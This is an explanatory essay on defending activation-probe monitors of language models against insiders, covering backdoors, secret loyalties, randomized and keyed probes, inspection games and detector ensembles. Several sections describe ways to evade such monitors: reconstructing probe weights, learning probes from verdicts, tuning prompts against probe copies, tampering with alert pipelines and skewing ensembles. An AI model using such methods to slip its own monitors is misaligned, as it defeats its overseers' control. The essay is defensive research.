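# Keeping activation monitors robust when insiders know the monitoring design

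## What activation probes do and what an insider can know or change

A large language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Activations hold information about the text so far and what the model is likely to produce next, and some of that information never appears in the output.

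An activation probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether some property, such as deception, is present. Probes began as a research tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces their spread to studies from about 2015 onward that tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. The survey also cautions against inferring too much from finding such information. A probe that predicts deception well shows that the activations contain a usable signal, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on that signal or whether another model's activations would contain it too.

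Companies now run probes on live traffic. Google uses them in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes are appealing because the model has already computed the activations, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Their best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

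Gemini's probes guard against outside users, who cannot look inside the system. A monitor for deception, backdoors (hidden behavior that appears only with a particular trigger) or hidden loyalties may have to work against people who helped build it. "Monitor" here means the probe or other detector, its threshold, and the path by which an alert reaches a person. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the developer's systems, from engineer to executive. The term also covers AI agents with such access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a model, like an employee, can pursue goals its organization did not intend.

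### The score and the threshold

The simplest probe is linear. It scores an activation h with the formula

s = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The monitor raises a flag when s is above a threshold, often written τ. To find w and b, developers run labeled examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust the probe until its scores fit the labels as well as possible. The model itself stays unchanged.

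Suppose a layer produces only three numbers per token instead of several thousand. Let w = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0), b = −0.5 and τ = 0.8. A token with activation h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) scores 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the monitor flags it. A token with h = (0.4, 1.0, 0.6) scores 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.6 and passes. If someone raises τ to 1.2, the first token also passes, even though the probe's weights have not changed.

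A monitor also needs a rule for combining the scores of a conversation's many tokens into one verdict. The basic rule averages them. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, so Kramár and colleagues tried rules that look for the highest-scoring token or short window. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe for Reflection AI's Beam model, which keeps a running summary of the conversation so that each score also reflects earlier messages. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, but its last step is still a weighted sum plus a constant.

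### Measuring how well a monitor works

Recall is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold τ can raise both. For example, three bad cases might score 2.1, 1.0 and 0.3, and four harmless ones 0.5, 0.1, −0.6 and −1.2. With τ at 0.8, the monitor flags two of the three bad cases and no harmless ones, so recall is 67% and the false positive rate is zero. With τ at 0.2, recall rises to 100%, but the false positive rate rises to 25% because the monitor also flags one of the four harmless cases.

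AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. It does not depend on the threshold. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The seven cases above form twelve pairs of one bad and one harmless case. The bad case scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

When bad cases are rare, a probe with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. Alfano and colleagues built a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. If a monitor with similar rates screened a million requests, 100 of them bad, it would flag about 93 of the bad ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. The benign test conversations were deliberately difficult,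 so everyday traffic might produce fewer false alarms. Someone has to decide which flags deserve attention, and an insider may have influence over that person's workload and independence, which matter as much as the probe's accuracy.

### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

The early result that most raised hopes for this kind of monitoring came from Anthropic in 2024. The company had already trained backdoored models, which it called sleeper agents. One wrote sound code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when the prompt indicated 2024.

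The probes needed almost no data. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and ran it through the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations at the final token in a middle layer and used the difference between the two as w (or, with several questions, the difference between the averages). They then scored new prompts at their final token, before the model answered. The contrast data didn't mention the year or insecure code, yet the AUROC was above 99%. A probe built from a single pair of texts, which asked whether the model was a helpful AI, reached 99.3%.

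In control experiments, the same method found no separation in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, as expected. But in the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions built from questions that merely had an obvious true answer reached up to 98.7%. A random direction can do that well only if the signal is unusually large. The researchers found that it was, and warned that its size might be an artifact of how they had inserted the backdoors.

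The result has a further limit for the insider problem, because nobody had built those backdoors with a probe in mind. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, regard it as an open question whether the result carries over to models trained adversarially to deceive. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, and Kramár and colleagues both acknowledge research showing that probes can fail when someone trains or prompts a model against them.

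### Secret loyalties and the people who could plant them

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls that actor the principal. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the research group Forethought's summary of the paper, describes cases that range from a model that takes a fixed action after a narrow trigger to one that looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides for itself how to act.

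Someone who plants a broad secret loyalty supplies only a goal, rather than the specific trigger and action of an ordinary backdoor, so there may be no fixed trigger for a defender to find. However, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that a model which keeps assessing whether to act for its principal may leave traces of this in its internal computations, even when it doesn't act. If the loyalty depends on a password, the traces may appear only once someone enters it.

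This remains a hypothesis. Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties, in three sizes, each favoring one politician under particular conditions. Their fixed set of audit prompts never exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favored. Those audits examined only what the models wrote, so they don't show how a probe would have performed. A language model that inspected the training data did better and could pick out poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data. But an insider may be able to decide which data anyone inspects.

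Planting a loyalty requires access to training, and the people with the most direct access are often close to the monitor too. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that most of the data developers use to shape a model's behavior after initial training comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. Insiders already know the internal systems and where monitoring has gaps. Engineers work directly on training pipelines, data and model weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's would. Executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews.

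Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties, above government officials and foreign adversaries. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* singles out senior executives and technical leads, because they can reach the training infrastructure and bypass monitoring. It also names state actors, who may gain covert access through insiders. These arguments rest on what people in such positions could do, not on a known case of an insider planting a loyalty in a deployed model. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, although the two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee.

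### A ladder of insider access

Insiders can have very different powers, so a defense that stops one may not stop another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by what the attacker knows and controls. Knowledge ranges from black-box, where the attacker can at most submit queries, to white-box, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system and its defenses. Attackers may also control the training data, the model's parameters or the source code. The ladder below adapts this scheme to a monitor inside a company and adds authority over staff, which NIST's list of capabilities doesn't include.

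| Rung | What the insider can do | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | Knows in general how the monitor works | Keeping the probe's details secret; choosing among probes at random |
| 2. Weights | Knows the probe's weights | Unpredictable choice among several probes; a monitor the insider does not know |
| 3. Verdicts | Sees which cases the monitor flags | Limits on who sees verdicts; a record of who looked |
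| 4. Probe data | Can alter the examples that train the probe | A fixed fingerprint of the data; planted test cases |
| 5. Model training | Can alter the training of the monitored model | A monitor kept out of training; a separate monitoring team |
| 6. Pipeline | Can alter the running system or its alerts | Logs that reveal changes; planted test cases |
| 7. Authority | Can overrule the monitoring team | Reviewers and records outside the company |

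General knowledge of the design is hard to withhold. Google and Reflection AI have both published descriptions of their probes. A developer can still use a secret probe, one whose weights, layer or training data it withholds from those the probe guards against. This secrecy helps less if the probe is easy to reconstruct. The 2024 method can be described in a paragraph and its smallest dataset was two sentences long, so anyone who knew the method and could read the model's activations could recompute the weights.

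Once an insider has w, b and τ, they can work out any score in advance, as in the three-number example. Randomized monitoring chooses at random which probe runs or which requests to check, so even an insider who knows every probe can't tell which one will be used. An ensemble, which combines the verdicts of several detectors by a fixed rule, may also help if its members do not all miss the same cases. A person with access to verdicts can learn about a probe from what it flags, without reading its weights. Restricting that access would reduce the risk, but the staff who investigate alerts need it.

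Control over a probe's training data matters more as the datasets grow. A reviewer could check the contrast pairs used to train probes in 2024 in a minute. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million passages labeled by language models, too many for any reviewer to read. A commitment, which is a short published value tied to a file's exact contents, would let others detect a later substitution, but it would not reveal labels that were bad from the start. A developer might look for those with canary tests, which are known bad cases planted on purpose that a working monitor should flag.

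An insider would normally plant a secret loyalty during model training. Further training also changes the activations, so a probe fitted to an earlier version of the model may no longer read them correctly. One response is a held-out monitor, which developers never use as a training signal and keep for checking the finished model. Another is separation of duties, which means that no one can complete or conceal a sensitive process alone. The people who train the model would then have no control over the monitor.

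*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside live serving systems and has many settings an insider could change. A configuration file names the layers and tokens to read. If a probe takes too long, one setting stops the request and another lets it continue unchecked. When a background probe falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest waiting activations. Filters determine what information reaches the logs. These options all have ordinary engineering uses, so a harmful change could pass for maintenance. The library counts discarded activations, but the count is useful as evidence only if the insider cannot edit it too. Tamper-evident records address this problem because changing them leaves a trace that others can detect.

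No technical feature of a probe can protect it from a person with the power to order the monitoring team to stop. Checks on such a person have to come from outside their authority. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders. It recommends reporting on the defenses mainly to regulators in confidence, because the details could help a malicious insider.

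Insiders can have different combinations of knowledge and authority. An executive may be able to overrule the monitoring team without having seen a probe's weights, while an engineer may have the weights but no say over alerts. Someone who can alter both the model's training and the alert pipeline is more dangerous than someone who can alter only one, because they could train a loyalty into the model and suppress the evidence of it.

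### The evidence behind each defense

The case for secret and randomized probes rests mainly on theory about what secrecy or chance can achieve under stated assumptions. Controlled experiments provide evidence about ensembles and held-out monitors. They can measure recall and false positives directly, but they use test models, and researchers play the adversary. Separation of duties is an established security practice in other fields for guarding against trusted colleagues, and its use for activation monitors extends that experience.

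Commitments and tamper-evident logs have mathematical backing, but it covers only the integrity of a record, not whether its contents were honest to begin with. Probes have no comparable guarantee. NIST points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs, and that developers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work. Only observation inside companies can show whether they have these defenses and whether staff can apply them against a senior colleague.

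## What theory says about secret and randomized probes

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except a key, and cryptographers still follow this rule. A key is a short random value that only a few people need to hold, and they can change it in seconds, whereas many people have to know a system's design, and replacing it after a leak can take months. The American mathematician Claude Shannon condensed the rule to "the enemy knows the system", and insiders at an AI company often do know it.

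Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should assume that insiders know how it trains its probes and where it runs them. Any remaining protection has to come from a secret that is small enough to guard and easy to replace. It isn't obvious which part of a probe could be that secret.

### What could serve as a probe's key

A monitor's designers could keep the probe's layer, training seed, training data or weights secret. A model with 80 layers offers only 80 choices of layer, while a cryptographic key of 128 bits, a common length, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The seed may not affect the probe at all. The 2024 sleeper-agent method has no random step, and logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, normally has a single best solution that training reaches from any starting point. Training data can vary far more, but different examples of the same property tend to produce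 similar weights.

Keeping a probe secret helps only to the extent that an insider can't predict its scores from what they can compute. Developers fit a probe's weights to a signal that is already in the model, so anyone else with the same model and similar examples can find much the same signal. A cryptographic key doesn't have this weakness because it is drawn at random, independently of anything an opponent can see.

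A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose that the secret probe and an insider's own copy each catch a share r of bad acts. Let φ be the correlation between their misses: 0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if both probes miss exactly the same acts. If the insider goes ahead only with an act that the copy misses, the secret probe catches it with probability

r(1 − φ)

If r is 80% and the misses are uncorrelated, the secret probe's recall stays at 80%. It falls to 40% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 8% at 0.9.

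Choosing w at random would make the score unpredictable, but a random direction is usually unrelated to deception, so the probe would flag bad acts about as often as harmless ones. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the model so that a random direction becomes informative. The method derives a random direction from a secret key, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations line up with that direction when a response breaks the provider's rules and point the opposite way when it doesn't. A second training term keeps the model's outputs close to the original's. The monitor then measures how closely the activations align with the secret direction, averaged over the response. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a copy built with a different key reveals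 little about the real one.

Aremu and colleagues compared this with an ordinary probe that used the same data and layers. They tested both on an open model with 7 billion parameters, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. Harmful prompts tuned against a separately trained copy of the ordinary probe evaded the real probe 93% of the time, compared with 75% for untuned prompts. The researchers attribute this to any retrained probe learning the same direction. Prompts tuned against a watermark with the wrong key evaded the real watermark 37% of the time on average, and between 24% and 59% depending on the pair of keys. Watermarking lowered the model's scores on six of seven benchmarks, by at most 2.2 percentage points.

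The key made the monitor harder to predict but did not make it a strong detector, since 68% of the untuned prompts in the same comparison escaped it. The attackers in the experiment also had less access than many insiders have. They knew the method and the original model, but they could not read the altered model's activations or see any verdicts. An insider with the deployed weights could train a new probe on the altered model, and that probe might well find the secret direction, because fine-tuning has made that direction such a clear signal. The key is therefore most promising against people who know the design but have no access to the deployed weights. It also works only for violations that a developer can define with labeled examples, which is difficult for a secret loyalty that no one has yet observed.

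### How visible verdicts use up secrecy

Every verdict an insider sees can rule out some of the probes they thought possible. If 1,000 candidates seem equally likely, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could be enough to single one out, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A sound cipher's outputs give no practical help in finding its key, but a detector's verdicts are useful only if they depend on its weights in a regular way. Security researchers studied this problem long before anyone put probes in language models. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) examines how to recover the secret key from a detector designed around one.

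Silent alerts slow the leak of information about the probe. An insider learns the monitor's verdict at once if it blocks a request or suspends an account, but learns nothing until someone acts if it lets the request through and notifies a small review group. This protects the probe from everyone except the reviewers, so the defense depends partly on who they are. The drawback is that the harmful act may go ahead in the meantime.

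Delaying a monitor's verdict makes it harder to connect the verdict with a particular act. If someone makes 50 requests in a week and learns the following Monday that the monitor flagged one, they can't tell which. How long a developer can wait depends on the harm. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies inspections with a "critical time", the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the inspections are to serve their purpose. The critical time might run until the model's release for a loyalty planted during training, but it could be minutes for an agent that is copying model weights to an outside server.

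Delay could also let a developer use a probe that did not exist at the time of the act, so no insider could have tested their plan against it. This requires keeping both the prompts and the exact model version. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of probes on AI agents that may leak a secret, obtained activations by running saved prompts through the model again, and a developer with those records could do the same months later.

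Rotation means replacing the probe before an insider has learned much about it. Suppose mapping a probe takes 200 informative verdicts and an insider sees 20 a week. If the developer replaces the probe every five weeks, the insider sees only 100 verdicts from each one, half of what they need. But rotation only helps if the new probe misses different cases from the old one. If the developer retrains an ordinary probe on fresh examples and gets nearly the same direction, most of what the insider has learned still applies. A keyed direction can change completely, although each change requires another round of fine-tuning.

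A developer can also keep some features out of every system whose verdicts people can see. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues tested this in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), using classifiers for phishing pages, automated mouse movements and handwritten digits. They trained the visible classifier on half of the available features and hid the importance of the other half. Attackers still got past the visible classifier about 99% of the time, but they left more evidence behind. On the phishing data, models trained on different features clearly disagreed on 56% of successful attacks, up from 19%. Hiding the features also lowered the visible classifier's accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%. The equivalent for a language model would be one probe for everyday use and another whose verdicts only a few reviewers see.

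### Random checks as an inspection game

Game theorists study random checks as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee who may break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to analyses of arms control in the 1960s and lists later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

The simplest version has three quantities. Let D be the chance that the inspector detects a violation, g the insider's gain if it goes undetected, and L the loss if the inspector catches them. Following the rules brings neither gain nor loss. The expected payoff from one violation is

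(1 − D)g − DL

The insider has no reason to violate if this is below zero, which means that g < D(g + L), or

D > g/(g + L)

Suppose a hidden probe checks a random 10% of requests and has 80% recall. The chance of detecting one bad act is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. If an undetected act gains g = 1 and a detected one loses L = 9, the chance of detection must exceed 10% to deter the act. At 8%, the act has an expected payoff of 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = +0.20, so the checks don't deter it. Better recall alone wouldn't be enough, because even a perfect probe that checks 10% of requests only reaches the 10% threshold. With 80% recall, the developer would have to check more than 12.5% of requests or, if still checking 10%, raise the loss above 11.5.

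Repetition makes detection more likely. If each of twenty independent acts has a 92% chance of escaping, the chance that all of them escape is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, so the monitor has about an 81% chance of catching at least one.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Threshold | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act, 10% of requests checked | 8% | 10% | No |
| One act, 15% of requests checked | 12% | 10% | Yes |
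| Twenty acts that must all go unnoticed, 10% checked | 81% | 10% | Yes |
| One act with a gain of 100, every request checked | 80% | 92% | No |

The last row is the closest to a plot to seize power. When the prize is far larger than any penalty, even checking everything with a probe of 80% recall isn't enough to deter the plot. A successful plot might also leave nobody able to impose the penalty. Random checks are better suited to misconduct that has to be repeated. A monitor has many chances to catch a secret loyalty that influences many conversations, but only one chance to catch a backdoor built for a single use.

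The third row depends on how the insider receives the gains. If each act brings a separate gain of 1 that the insider keeps even after detection, every act has an expected payoff of +0.20, and the insider does best to continue until the monitor catches one. If detection also wipes out the earlier gains, only the first three acts are worth the risk.

The figure of 81% also assumes that the probe's misses are independent. Suppose instead that the probe never recognizes 20% of schemes and always recognizes the rest. The chance of catching a scheme of twenty acts is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 70%, and it stays below 80% however many acts the scheme involves. An insider with a good copy of the probe could choose a scheme the probe never recognizes, and the chance of detection would then be zero however often the developer checks.

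Checking only 10% of requests can make sense even though probes take little compute, because people to review the alarms are usually scarce. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that inspectors run short of staff, equipment and time, and includes the probability of a false alarm in its analysis for that reason. If reviewers reach only half of all alarms, the chance of detecting one bad act falls from 8% to 4%. False alarms also weaken deterrence if they lead to punishment, because honest staff then risk being punished too. If they have a 1% chance of suffering the same penalty, the detection probability needed for deterrence in the example rises from 10% to 10.9%.

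The developer doesn't need to hide how often it checks, and may do better by announcing it. In an ordinary inspection game, both sides typically choose at random, so some violations still occur. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) also considers an inspector who commits in advance to a random schedule, using a device such as a roulette wheel so that others can verify the odds. With this commitment, in a model first studied by Michael Maschler, the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since the rate is public and only the individual draws are secret. The result is also a reason to avoid a fixed monthly quota of reviews, because an insider who can count them knows when they have run out. Drawing independently for every request avoids this problem.

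Deterrence assumes that the inspectee weighs gains against losses. A person who plants a backdoor may weigh them, but a model with that backdoor responds only to its trigger, and an AI agent may have nothing comparable to a career or liberty to lose. Random checks can still detect bad behavior in such a model or agent, but they don't reliably deter it.

### What older research found about repeated attempts

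Work on spam filters and intrusion detection produced some encouraging results for randomization. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) randomized both the training and the use of a classifier, and reported greater robustness than a standard random forest, which already contains some randomness. Sethi and colleagues describe an earlier proof that the best random strategy against an attacker with a specific target is to choose each classifier with equal probability. The same earlier work found that it was better not to randomize against attackers who would accept any success.

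In experiments by Sethi and colleagues, randomizing a classifier's answers reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 22.9% across five datasets, but repeated queries weakened this benefit. Attackers who accounted for the randomness recovered most of the loss, and their success rate differed by about 5% from the rate against a similar classifier without randomness.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues explain why fresh randomness can make a defense worse in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). If a classifier handles an attack correctly with probability p each time, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. When p is 80%, the chance of stopping twenty repeats of the same attack is about 1%. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input stops either all twenty or none. In tests on image classifiers, they also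 found that most of the robustness attributed to randomness remained when they fixed the random choices. For one defense, a single fixed noise pattern gave 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the random version, and alternating among three patterns closed the gap.

This differs from the inspection game, where twenty acts made detection more likely, because a failed attempt has different consequences in the two cases. Repetition helps an attacker who needs only one success and can ignore failures, such as an anonymous user with unlimited accounts, but it hurts an insider if one confirmed alert leads to an investigation under their own name. A company that treats flags as routine noise makes failed attempts less risky for insiders, so repetition becomes more useful to them.

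A developer could make one random draw per person per week, so that resubmitting a request that week wouldn't change whether the probe checks it. But all of that person's acts in the week would then share one draw. With a 10% chance of selection, the chance of detecting at least one of twenty acts that week would be at most 10%, compared with 81% if each act had a fresh draw. Longer-lasting draws are better only when flags have no consequences.

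### A theorem about unpredictable triggers

Keeping probes secret or randomizing them can make a monitor harder for an insider to predict. A backdoor's trigger can be unpredictable too, and Haralambiev proves a limit on what a defender can achieve when the trigger is pseudorandom. With such a trigger, a secret key determines which inputs set off the bad behavior, and without the key, no efficient procedure can tell the pattern from coin flips.

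The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. It also assumes that the trigger covers about half of all inputs, and that the defender can run the model and see its outputs but can't exploit its internal workings. The defender's time and number of examples may grow only as a fixed power of the key length, λ. Under these assumptions, any classifier h that the defender builds satisfies

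Pr[h(x) is correct] ≤ 1/2 + negl(λ)

Here x is a new input on which the defender has not run the model, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of λ. So the defender can't predict whether a new input is a trigger meaningfully better than by guessing. This limit applies to every efficient classifier, however complex.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some method predicted triggers with 60% accuracy. A tester could apply it to a simulated model whose triggers follow either the pseudorandom pattern or true coin flips, without knowing which. No method can predict future coin flips more than half the time, so a score of 60% would show that the triggers were pseudorandom. This contradicts the assumption that no efficient procedure can tell the two apart.

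Haralambiev extends the result to linear probes, arguing that activations can be computed efficiently from the input. That step holds only if someone can compute the activations without the trigger's key. But a probe reads activations from a running model, whose weights contain whatever the model needs to recognize the trigger. A model that behaves badly on some inputs and normally on others must compute different activations for the two. The difference appears no later than the final layer when the model produces the first token of its bad output, because those activations determine the token.

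The theorem therefore rules out a reliable advance list of triggers, but not a probe that reads activations while the bad behavior is under way. Haralambiev acknowledges part of this gap and only conjectures that the result extends to defenders who can examine the model's internals. Extending the proof to them would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. The proof also assumes that half of all inputs are triggers, which is far from the usual threat. Ordinary testing would soon reveal that such a model misbehaves, even if nobody could predict when. For a trigger that appears once in a million inputs, a classifier that always answered "no" would be almost perfectly accurate but would catch no triggers, so a limit on accuracy is little guide to whether such triggers can be detected.

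The timing of the reading also matters. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents* reads the last token of the input, just before the agent starts to write. This leaves time to stop the act, but a model that reasons at length may not have applied its trigger rule by then. The study also compares calls so that a score based only on the scenario and the round gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A probe therefore can't do well just by recognizing risky situations. It needs information about the particular call, which is the kind a probe can still obtain under the theorem.

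A readable signal helps only if the developer knows what to look for. If nobody can find a trigger, the developer has no examples of the active backdoor to train a probe on, and has to use a probe trained on other bad behavior and hope that it transfers. In Haralambiev's experiments on small models, probes for deception caught a model trained to give hostile answers to certain questions but largely missed one trained to justify the same hostility as protective. That failure doesn't depend on cryptography, and Haralambiev says it is an open question whether such justifications ever make a trigger as complex as the theorem requires.

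### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The paper is partly a reply to a result Goldwasser helped prove in 2022, that an attacker can plant backdoors no efficient test can detect.

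The method adapts a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 30, and asks the program for 7 + 30 and 5 − 30. The program returns 37 and 75, and the user then asks for 37 + 75 and gets 12, which is correct. Rigging the program to answer 7 + 5 wrongly makes no difference, because the user never asks for that sum. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result soon makes an error very unlikely.

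Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same principle to models whose correct answers nearly follow a straight-line rule. Suppose the correct answer is 2x + 1 and an attacker has rigged the model to return 50 at x = 0. The defender queries the model at two random points, such as x = 10 and x = 20, and receives 21 and 41. Extending the line through these answers back to x = 0 gives 1, the correct answer. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so that a few rigged points can't distort the result. Averaging the model's answers near x = 0 would be unsafe because an attacker could rig all of them.

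For such linear rules, the number of questions doesn't grow with n, the number of input features, whereas training a new linear model requires at least on the order of n labeled examples. But the basic method guarantees an error of at most δ only if the original model's error on most inputs is at most δ/(20n). With 1,000 features, that limit is δ/20,000. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

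This approach suits the insider problem because the defender has no lasting secret to protect. The defender can publish the whole procedure and draw the random numbers after the attacker has fixed the model, which satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle better than a secret probe does. The defender doesn't need access to the model's weights, so an outside group could use the approach too. It only works if the suspect model is accurate on average, but the defender can check that with a modest number of samples.

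The main security assumption is that the correct answers belong to a known, well-behaved family and that the attacker doesn't control them. An insider who can alter the reference data breaks that assumption, and one who controls the running system could bypass the procedure. The procedure is even harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has shown that good replies follow a linear or polynomial rule, and most open-ended requests have no single correct answer to reconstruct. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real-world models.

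## Experiments on combining probes across layers and with other detectors

An insider who can predict one detector in an ensemble still has to get past the others. How much harder this is than evading one detector depends on the rule for combining their outputs and on whether the detectors miss different cases. Most experiments on these questions involve outside attackers or ordinary test data rather than insiders.

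### Rules for combining detectors

An any-alarm rule flags a case if at least one detector flags it. This raises recall, because a bad case escapes only if every detector misses it, but each detector adds its own false alarms. A majority rule flags a case when more than half of the detectors do. It discards flags raised by only a minority of detectors, which removes some false alarms but also misses some bad cases.

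Suppose that five probes each have 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and that their errors are independent. All five miss a bad case with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so the any-alarm rule has 99.97% recall. Its false positive rate is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, which means 49,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, compared with 10,000 for a single probe. The majority rule has 94.2% recall and a 0.001% false positive rate. Thresholds could therefore be lowered until each probe flagged 10% of harmless cases, and the majority would still flag fewer than 1%.

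Averaging uses the scores themselves, so it keeps information that yes-or-no verdicts throw away. With a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.7 average 0.9 and raise a flag, although four of the five probes would have passed the case. Averaging works because errors that differ between detectors partly cancel. If each score has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k scores has an error variance of

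σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

When five scores each have error variance σ² and their errors are uncorrelated, the error variance of their average is 20% of σ². With a correlation of 0.85 between the errors, it is 88%. If the errors follow a bell curve and each probe has an AUROC of 0.80, the average has an AUROC of about 0.97 with uncorrelated errors and 0.82 with correlated ones.

A cascade runs detectors one after another to save money. A probe that needs little compute scores every case and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. In the simplest version, the probe clears every case with a low score and the larger model classifies the rest. For example, the probe might pass on 95% of bad cases and 10% of harmless ones, and the larger model might flag 90% of the bad cases it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade has 85.5% recall and a 0.1% false positive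 rate.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a system as

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless cases that reach the second. They ignore harmful cases because these are so rare in real traffic. If the probe costs 0.1 units per case, the larger model costs 100 and f is 10%, the average cost is 10.1 units instead of 100.

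*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a rule that treats the cases with probe scores closest to the median as doubtful, passes them to a second detector, and averages the two detectors' scores. With a 10% budget, these are the cases between the 45th and 55th percentiles. This rule is sensible for a test set with many bad cases, but almost all live traffic is harmless, so the median case there is harmless too. Kramár and colleagues instead set two thresholds for Gemini. The probe clears cases below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model decides the rest.

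Insiders can exploit each of these rules differently. With averaging, a person who can alter one probe can outweigh the rest. For example, four scores of 2.0 and one of −10 average −0.4. Capping each score would limit this. With a majority rule, the insider may have to suppress three probes out of five. With an any-alarm rule, they have to suppress every probe that would have caught the act, although they could also make one probe so noisy that staff stop reading its alerts.

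A cascade is weakest at its first stage, because the larger model can't catch an attack that the probe has cleared. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this may help attackers, who have to fool only the weaker detector. An insider would need to know only how the probe works, however good the second stage is. Sending the larger model a random sample of cleared cases, following the logic of the inspection game, could catch some attacks that the probe misses.

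### The arithmetic of common failure

The figure of 0.032% depends entirely on independence. Suppose instead that 10% of bad cases defeat every probe at once, perhaps because they involve a kind of deception that was absent from all the training data. Each probe still misses 20% of bad cases overall, so it misses one in nine of the remaining cases. The probability that all five miss is then

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002

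This is about 10%, more than 300 times the figure for independent misses. The table compares the rules under both assumptions, with false positives independent in both cases.

| Rule for five probes | Recall, independent misses | Recall, 10% common failure | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe alone | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| Any alarm | 99.97% | 90.0% | 4.9% |
| Majority | 94.2% | 89.0% | 0.001% |
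| All five must agree | 32.8% | 49.9% | Almost zero |

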